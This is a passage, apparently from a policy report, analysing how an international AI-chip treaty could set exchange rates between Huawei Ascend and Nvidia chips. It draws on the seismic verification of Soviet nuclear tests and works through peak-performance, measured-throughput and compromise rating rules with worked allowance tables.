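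Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens these waves, while the colder rock under the Soviet test sites lets them through. The same explosion therefore looked bigger in Kazakhstan. American scientists had seen a similar effect at home in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula for large explosions as

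log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The largest Soviet nuclear tests after 1976 had a seismic magnitude of about 6.2. Their estimated yield depends on how much one subtracts from that figure to allow for the geology.

| Correction | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| None | 631 |
| 0.2, which the US government adopted in 1977 | 355 |
| 0.45, which Evernden and Marsh supported for the main Soviet site | 173 |

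A US government panel had agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting. According to van der Vink and Paine, it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh thought small errors in the formula or differences in the rock could explain the remaining excess over 150 kilotons.

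An inspector could make the same kind of mistake by applying Nvidia's MFU to Ascend chips. If chip B reaches 25% of its peak but the inspector assumes chip A's 40%, chip B's rating is 60% too high. The treaty would then allow its owner only 1.25 million chips instead of 2 million.

Better measurement alone did not settle the argument over Soviet tests. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for Congress, called verification political as well as technical, because people who disagree about a treaty's value will also disagree about how much certainty it needs. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the uncertainty to avoid a complete test ban. Paine worked for an advocacy group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, but later measurements support the pair's view that the Soviet Union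 had probably complied.

Those measurements came partly from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories had met in Geneva the year before to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country then exploded a device at its own test site while scientists from the other measured the yield, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The Americans favoured CORRTEX, which measures how quickly the shock wave crushes a cable in a hole near the bomb.

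In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American device at 155 to 163 kilotons, which appeared to exceed the treaty limit. The State Department said the test was within the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* used seismic waves to calculate 113 kilotons for the Soviet device, very close to the on-site measurements, and concluded that the result supported earlier findings of Soviet compliance.

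Governments could run a similar experiment with chips. Each side would bring engineers to the other's data centre, run the same programs on Ascend and Nvidia hardware, and compare its measurements with the host's. This would expose faulty instruments and different ways of counting operations before anyone made an accusation.

A similar calibration could not fix a chip's throughput rating for long, because throughput improves with software. The correction for the rock under Kazakhstan, used to estimate the yield of Soviet nuclear tests, stayed valid from one test to the next, but a correction for immature software can be out of date within weeks. Throughput is also easier to understate. A Soviet designer who wanted a reading of 113 kilotons had to set off a smaller explosion and give up the benefit of a larger one, while a chip owner can run the chips slowly for the inspectors and at full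 speed the next day.

Errors in speed tests also differ from errors in seismic estimates, because a host can bias every test in the same direction. Van der Vink and Paine explain that combining three independent seismic methods, each accurate to within a factor of 2, reduces the random uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. A country that cheated could not count on those errors being in its favour. When a host slows its software, however, every speed test in the building gives a low result, and averaging the results does not bring the inspectors closer to what the chips can do.

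## What each rule would do to the two sides: fairness, incentives and worked exchange rates

A country with slow software is allowed extra chips only if the exchange rate depends on software. Suppose a treaty capped each country at 100,000 H100-equivalents and China filled its allowance with Ascend 910Cs. A 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100 by peak performance, so China could hold about 127,000 of them. If the treaty instead used the 910C's reported inference performance, 60% of an H100's, China could hold about 167,000. The 60% figure comes without a description of the test, so it serves only as an example here.

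Suppose the 60% is accurate when the two sides sign. The 127,000 chips that the peak rule allows China then do the work of 76,000 H100s, 24% below the cap, while the 167,000 allowed by the throughput rule do the work of 100,000. If Huawei's software later lets the 910C use as much of its peak as the H100 does, each 910C will do 0.79 of an H100's work. The fleet allowed by the peak rule will then match 100,000 H100s, and the fleet allowed by the throughput rule will match 132,000, 32% over the cap.

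Loose wording can also change the number of chips allowed. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire writes that the 910C performs 60% as well as the H100, and later that the H100 is 60% better. The second wording makes a 910C worth 1 ÷ 1.6, or 0.625, of an H100, so China could hold 160,000 chips instead of 167,000.

Other measurements of the same chip give a much wider range. The training rows below divide the peak rating by the utilization ratios found earlier, which are 1.21 for a small dense model and about 2 for a large sparse one. Both ratios come from older Ascend chips, so applying them to the 910C is a guess. Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* gives CloudMatrix a total memory bandwidth of 1,229 trillion bytes per second for 384 chips, so the memory row uses 3.2 trillion per chip.

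| Basis | Rating of a 910C | Chips allowed | Fleet's H100-equivalents by peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | 0.790 | 127,000 | 100,000 |
| Reported inference | 0.600 | 167,000 | 132,000 |
| Training, small dense model | 0.653 | 153,000 | 121,000 |
| Training, large sparse model | 0.395 | 253,000 | 200,000 |
| Decode, compared with SGLang's H100 result | 0.895 | 112,000 | 88,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.955 | 105,000 | 83,000 |

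The choice of number format matters as much to the American side. The cap allows 44,000 B300s if the treaty rates them in 8-bit arithmetic and 29,000 if it rates them in 4-bit.

### Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It adds up the number of chips that each source of memory could support. The 950PR uses cheaper memory that China makes in quantity. The 910C uses up a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory, plus memory smuggled in during 2025. The 950DT uses new Chinese memory and some memory smuggled in during 2026. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

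Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit performance by the H100's. For the 910C, it uses peak 16-bit performance instead. The table repeats this calculation and adds one for memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents by peak | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 358,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | 411,000 |
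| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 162,000 | 382,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 1,150,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents by peak performance. Epoch AI publishes a bandwidth comparison only for the 240,000 Ascends with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and finds that Nvidia ships 71 times as much total memory bandwidth as those chips provide. That puts Nvidia at about 20.3 million H100-equivalents by bandwidth.

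The next table applies each basis to both companies' entire output. It assumes that the utilization gap between the tested Ascends and the H100 holds for all Ascends, and that newer Nvidia chips achieve the same utilization as the H100.

| Basis | Huawei (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | 880,000 | 26 |
| Reported inference | 668,000 | 34 |
| Training, small dense model | 727,000 | 32 |
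| Training, large sparse model | 440,000 | 52 |
| Decode | 1,000,000 | 23 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,150,000 | 18 |

Nvidia is far ahead on every basis. Even if one Ascend counted as one Nvidia chip, Nvidia would have made four times as many.

American analysts who compare the two countries therefore mostly argue about volume. McGuire says the best single measure of a country's AI hardware production is aggregate computing power, which is the performance of each chip times the number made. He estimates that even if Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026, an assumption he considers very aggressive, its total would be only about 4% of Nvidia's. Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered the number of H200 chips Nvidia sells to China more important than the decision to sell them at all.

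The counts are also at least as uncertain as the software discount. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. The top of that range is 33% above the bottom, about the same as the difference between rating a 910C at 0.79 and at 0.60.

### When the exchange rate matters

The exchange rate affects China only if the cap is close to the amount of compute China has or could soon make. Under an equal cap of 5 million H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output would fit several times over, whichever measure the treaty used. Under a cap of one million, it would fit if the treaty counted peak performance but exceed the cap by 15% if it counted memory bandwidth. Under a cap of 100,000, the year's 430,000 910Cs alone would exceed the limit. China would have to give up 303,000 of them if each counted as 0.79 H100-equivalents,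 or 263,000 if each counted as 0.60.

One way to judge the 32% overshoot is by how long factories would take to produce it. At a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the extra 32,000 equal 13 days of Huawei's 2026 output and about 12 hours of Nvidia's. At a cap of one million, the extra 320,000 would equal over four months of Huawei's output. The larger overshoot matters more, especially if the treaty had closed the production lines and restarting them took time.

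Another way is to convert compute into time. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If each further tenfold increase is worth the same, 32% more compute is worth six weeks to three months. The conversion is very rough, but it suggests that the rating dispute is about months of lead, while the difference in production is worth more than a year.

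The balance could change during a long treaty. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's on-paper lead per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, compared with the threefold gap between the 910C and the B200 in its *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. A 32% error on that output would equal 4 to 6 million H100s, far more than Huawei's total output in 2026.

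### The case for delivered throughput

The fairness argument against a peak rule is that a cap is meant to limit how much AI work each side can do, and circuits that sit idle because the software is poor do no work. Under a peak rule with a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, China would get 76,000 H100s' worth of work from its full allowance, while the United States would get 100,000. China would be giving up the right to add chips in return for parity in peak specifications only.

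China would also have to buy and power any extra chips it was allowed. Liao gives the CloudMatrix 384's power use as 559 kilowatts, or 1.46 kilowatts per chip, so the 40,000 additional 910Cs would need 58 megawatts. Even with equal allowances, China would pay more than the United States. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, filling a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, measured by peak 8-bit performance, would cost China $4.0 billion and the United States $1.8 billion.

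Chinese engineers and officials described the software problem at length in documents about running their own data centres, where they had no treaty to influence, so China did not invent it to get a better deal. According to 中国电子报 (2023), the computer scientist Zheng Weimin estimated that Chinese supercomputers running real software reach only 10–20% of their ideal speed. The journal article *大模型时代我国高密度算力安全及发展研究* (王, 龚 and colleagues, 2026) lists an incomplete and highly dependent software stack among five main challenges for China's computing power.

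CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, also uses the phrase "effective computing power" (有效算力) in its 2025 report on AI data centres, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*. It writes that a cluster's utilization determines how much effective computing power the data centre can supply, and that an MFU of 40–50% is quite good in practice. A Chinese negotiator could cite this as an established domestic standard.

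A discount on Ascend's rating might also help bring China into the treaty. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject any deal that makes it permanently second, and an agreement that China refuses to sign would not limit anyone's chips. If a discount of a quarter were enough to bring China in, the United States might consider it a small concession, given the difference in production.

### Problems with "effective computing power"

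Chinese writers use "utilization" to mean at least two things, including MFU and the share of capacity in use. CAICT's 40–50% is MFU. *从一度电到“一度算力”* (王 and 杨, 2026) quotes Fang Lei, chairman of the cloud company DataCanvas, as saying that most customers other than model developers struggle to use more than 20% of a GPU on one business task. He compares it to renting a car for a month and driving it for two or three days. TMTPost's *Ascend AI Computing Power Outperforms Nvidia A100, Says Huawei Executive* reports Huawei's claim of over 90% utilization in its computing clusters. That is too high to be MFU and probably also describes the share of capacity in use.

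A treaty that promised equal effective computing power without defining it could allow a country extra chips because it schedules work poorly. Putting idle chips to work is easier than speeding up slow ones. In November 2025 Huawei released Flex:AI, software that distributes computing resources among tasks. Notebookcheck's *Huawei set to double AI chip utilization rate* (2025) describes it as a way to double utilization. If negotiators had counted chips at a fifth of their speed because they were in use only 20% of the time, their owner could have held five times as many and then used them during the idle hours.

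Chinese official statistics don't discount for utilization. A glossary from the Beijing city government, *名词解释*, defines computing power as the ability to process data and output results, which sounds like throughput, but gives floating-point operations per second as the usual unit. CAICT puts China's AI computing power in June 2025 at 788 billion billion 16-bit operations per second, without deducting for utilization. That equals about 797,000 H100s at peak, counting chips of all makes. An American negotiator would cite CAICT's figure if China asked for a discount.

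Huawei's marketing also complicates the fairness argument. Huawei showed a 1,024-chip Ascend 950 system at a Shanghai exhibition in July 2026, and 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, describes Chinese companies moving from comparing single chips to whole systems. The head of Huawei's cloud business argues that China's strengths in bandwidth, networks and energy can make up for weaker chips, according to Geopolitechs' *CEO of Huawei Cloud*. If he is right, a large discount on each chip would be unjustified. Epoch AI thinks large systems could narrow the gap but finds too little evidence from real workloads to assume they close it.

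### Replies to the fairness argument

But a side allowed extra chips because its throughput is low could improve its software and keep the chips. CAICT reports that engineers in Guangdong tuned DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model on an Ascend system and raised throughput per card by 2.5 to 4.3 times. CAICT doesn't say how good the starting point was, and the first round of tuning is usually the easiest. Still, a throughput rating set before that work would afterwards have been too low by a factor of at least 2.5.

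China also has official targets for such gains. A government task list, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, calls for a platform by 2026 that raises training efficiency by at least 30% and inference efficiency by at least 50% over the prevailing level. The targets are not specific to Ascend. If the 910C met the inference target while H100 software did not improve, its rating would rise from 0.60 to 0.90, and the 167,000 chips would be equivalent to 150,000 H100s.

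Supporters of a throughput rule can answer that the treaty should measure again, but a country that improved its software would then be allowed fewer chips. If Huawei's engineers raised the 910C from 0.60 to 0.79, China would have to switch off 40,000 chips and would have the same total throughput as before. It would save electricity, which is some incentive, but it would get no more AI work done. A lower score, on the other hand, would immediately allow China more chips, about 2,800 for each hundredth off a rating near 0.60.

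Under a peak rule, a country keeps everything it gains from better software. People who want the treaty to slow AI down may see that as a defect, because total AI work would keep growing under a fixed cap. A throughput cap would serve their purpose better by holding that work constant, but it would require frequent, honest measurement, and nobody knows how inspectors could make the measurement honest.

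The third reply is that if a party leaves the treaty, the other side faces whatever that party's chips can do with the best software available, including software that inspectors never saw. Peak performance is an upper bound on that capability, while measured speed is only a lower bound. A security planner would therefore count the 167,000 chips as 132,000 H100s from the treaty's first day. Someone who cared mainly about equal benefits while the treaty lasts would count them as 100,000. Much of the disagreement over fairness comes from this difference in aims, which measurement can't resolve.

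### Who wants a high rating

Under a cap, each government wants its own chips rated low and the other side's rated high. Other arrangements can reverse that preference.

Suppose the treaty required each country to retire 100,000 H100-equivalents instead of capping what it kept. China would have to scrap 127,000 910Cs at a rating of 0.79 and 167,000 at 0.60, so it would now argue for the higher rating. It would also want a higher rating if countries received shares of a jointly owned data centre in proportion to the chips they contributed. A treaty could offset these incentives by using the same rating for the chips a country keeps and the chips it retires. Any change in the rating would then help China on one count and hurt it on the other, though the two effects would cancel out only if the quantities were similar.

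Export controls give sellers a reason to want low ratings. When the October 2022 rules stopped Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 to China, it launched the A800 and H800 to comply (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026).

Export policy creates the opposite incentive for Huawei's chips. McGuire writes that fear of Huawei as a serious competitor helped persuade the Trump administration to allow H200 sales, so an Ascend that looks strong helps Chinese buyers get Nvidia chips. AI Frontiers gives the H200 about 32% more peak processing power than the 910C. The lead is 67% using the reported 60% figure for inference. If American policy allowed exports of chips up to 1.5 times as good as China's best, the H200 would qualify on peak performance but not on the reported inference figure.

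American writers would also have to reverse their arguments. McGuire, who opposes the H200 sales, cites the 60% figure to show how much China would gain from them. Under a cap, the same figure would support allowing China more chips. McGuire uses TPP for his totals, as Epoch AI does, and an American negotiator would probably defend that measure.

Companies and their governments may also want different things. Huawei has to persuade customers that Ascend is fast, and the TMTPost article reports an executive's claim that it outperforms Nvidia's A100. If a cap made low ratings valuable, Beijing might prefer Huawei to stop making such claims.

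### Compromises between the two rules

Several rules fall between a pure peak rating and a measured one. The table compares them using the same cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents and the same chip. The last two columns assume that a 910C does 0.60 of an H100's work when the treaty is signed and 0.79 once its software has caught up.

| Rule | 910Cs allowed | Work at signature (H100s) | Work after software catches up (H100s) |
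|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | 127,000 | 76,000 | 100,000 |
| Throughput, measured once | 167,000 | 100,000 | 132,000 |
| Peak with a factor of 0.87 | 145,000 | 87,000 | 115,000 |
| Factor that expires | 167,000, falling to 127,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 after expiry |
| Separate ratings, all chips declared for training | 153,000 | 92,000 | 121,000 |
| Higher of training and decode | 112,000 | 67,000 | 88,000 |
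| Peak with a larger allowance | 167,000 | 100,000 | 132,000 |

The parties could agree on one factor for each chip family and multiply each chip's peak by it, much as US officials weighted peaks in APP. A factor of 0.76 would reproduce the 60% rating, while 0.87 is roughly halfway between that and no discount. With 0.87, China would be 13% short at signature and at most 15% over later, so neither side would bear the full error. Once the factor is in the treaty, a government gains nothing by keeping its software slow. The parties would still have to agree on a factor for each new family, and a government could ask for a lower one each time Huawei or Nvidia changed its design.

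**A factor that expires.** The discount could instead shrink on a fixed schedule. If the rating rose from 0.60 to 0.79 in equal steps over four years, the numbers would be:

| Years after signature | Rating | 910Cs allowed | Work with no software progress (H100s) | Work if software caught up at once (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 167,000 | 100,000 | 132,000 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 154,000 | 93,000 | 122,000 |
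| 2 | 0.695 | 144,000 | 86,000 | 114,000 |
| 3 | 0.743 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 106,000 |
| 4 | 0.790 | 127,000 | 76,000 | 100,000 |

This gives China a reason to improve its software quickly, because it loses chips on schedule regardless and keeps any gains it makes early. Inspectors don't need to run speed tests after the treaty is signed. The weak point is that China would have to retire about 10,000 chips a year even if its software had not improved. It might refuse to give up chips while still behind. Negotiators could make this easier by timing the steps to match when old hardware is retired.

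**Separate ratings for training and inference** would reflect the evidence better, since a 910C is worth 0.653 of an H100 in one of the training comparisons and 0.895 in decode. If China used half its allowance for each, it could hold 77,000 training chips and 56,000 inference chips. But the same chip can do both jobs, so China could declare everything as training hardware, hold 153,000 chips and then use them all for decode, where they would match 137,000 H100s. The rule therefore works only if inspectors can tell what each chip is doing for as long as the treaty lasts.

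**The higher of two measurements.** If each chip counts at the higher of its training and decode scores, nobody needs to monitor how its owner uses the chip. An owner who slowed only the training test would gain nothing, because the decode score would still count. However, China could hold only 112,000 910Cs, fewer than under the peak rule, so measuring throughput would no longer help the side with weaker software.

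The parties could also count each chip by the higher of its compute and memory bandwidth ratios to the H100, much as Scher and colleagues pair a compute limit with a memory limit. Each H20 would then count as 1.19 H100s, and the cap would allow 84,000 H20s instead of 668,000. This rule would account for the fast memory that TPP ignores. It would also cut the number of 950DTs allowed from 198,000 to 84,000, but B300s only from 44,000 to 42,000, so China would want something in return.

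A third version would combine the agreed AI workload with a simple matrix multiplication. Huawei already supplies a tool for the multiplication, *Computing Power Test*, which multiplies matrices repeatedly and calculates the chip's speed from the number of operations and the time taken. If Ascend and Nvidia chips both reached about 80% of peak on such a test, the 910C's rating could not fall much below 0.79, however slowly it ran the AI model. The result would be close to that of the peak rule, with a measurement added as a check.

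The treaty could rate the 910C at its full 0.79 and give China a larger cap of 132,000 H100-equivalents, instead of discounting the chip's rating. This allows the same 167,000 chips as the 60% rating, but negotiators would set the concession directly and could change it without reopening the technical annex. The larger cap would also apply to new hardware, so China could replace its 910Cs with about 261,000 Ascend 950s without anyone first having to measure the 950's software.

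The allowance could also expire, or China could receive it in stages. The Carnegie Endowment suggested something similar for the H200, with Washington limiting the number of chips and using each shipment as leverage. The main difficulty is political. American critics would object to a treaty that openly gave China a 32% higher cap, even though a discounted rating has the same effect and is harder to notice. Chinese officials might dislike the implication that their chips need an allowance. But each side would know what it had conceded, and neither could increase the concession by running its chips slowly.

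**A cap on work instead of chips.** Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can set its threshold in total operations as well as in operations per second. Fang proposes billing customers on the same principle, for the computation they use, in units of 312 TFLOP/s for one hour. A treaty could limit each country to, say, 1.25 × 10²⁷ model FLOP a year, which is what 100,000 H100s would do at an MFU of 40%. This cap would need no exchange rate, because an operation counts the same on either chip. But inspectors would have to meter all AI work in both countries, and each side could stockpile unlimited idle chips to use after the treaty ended.
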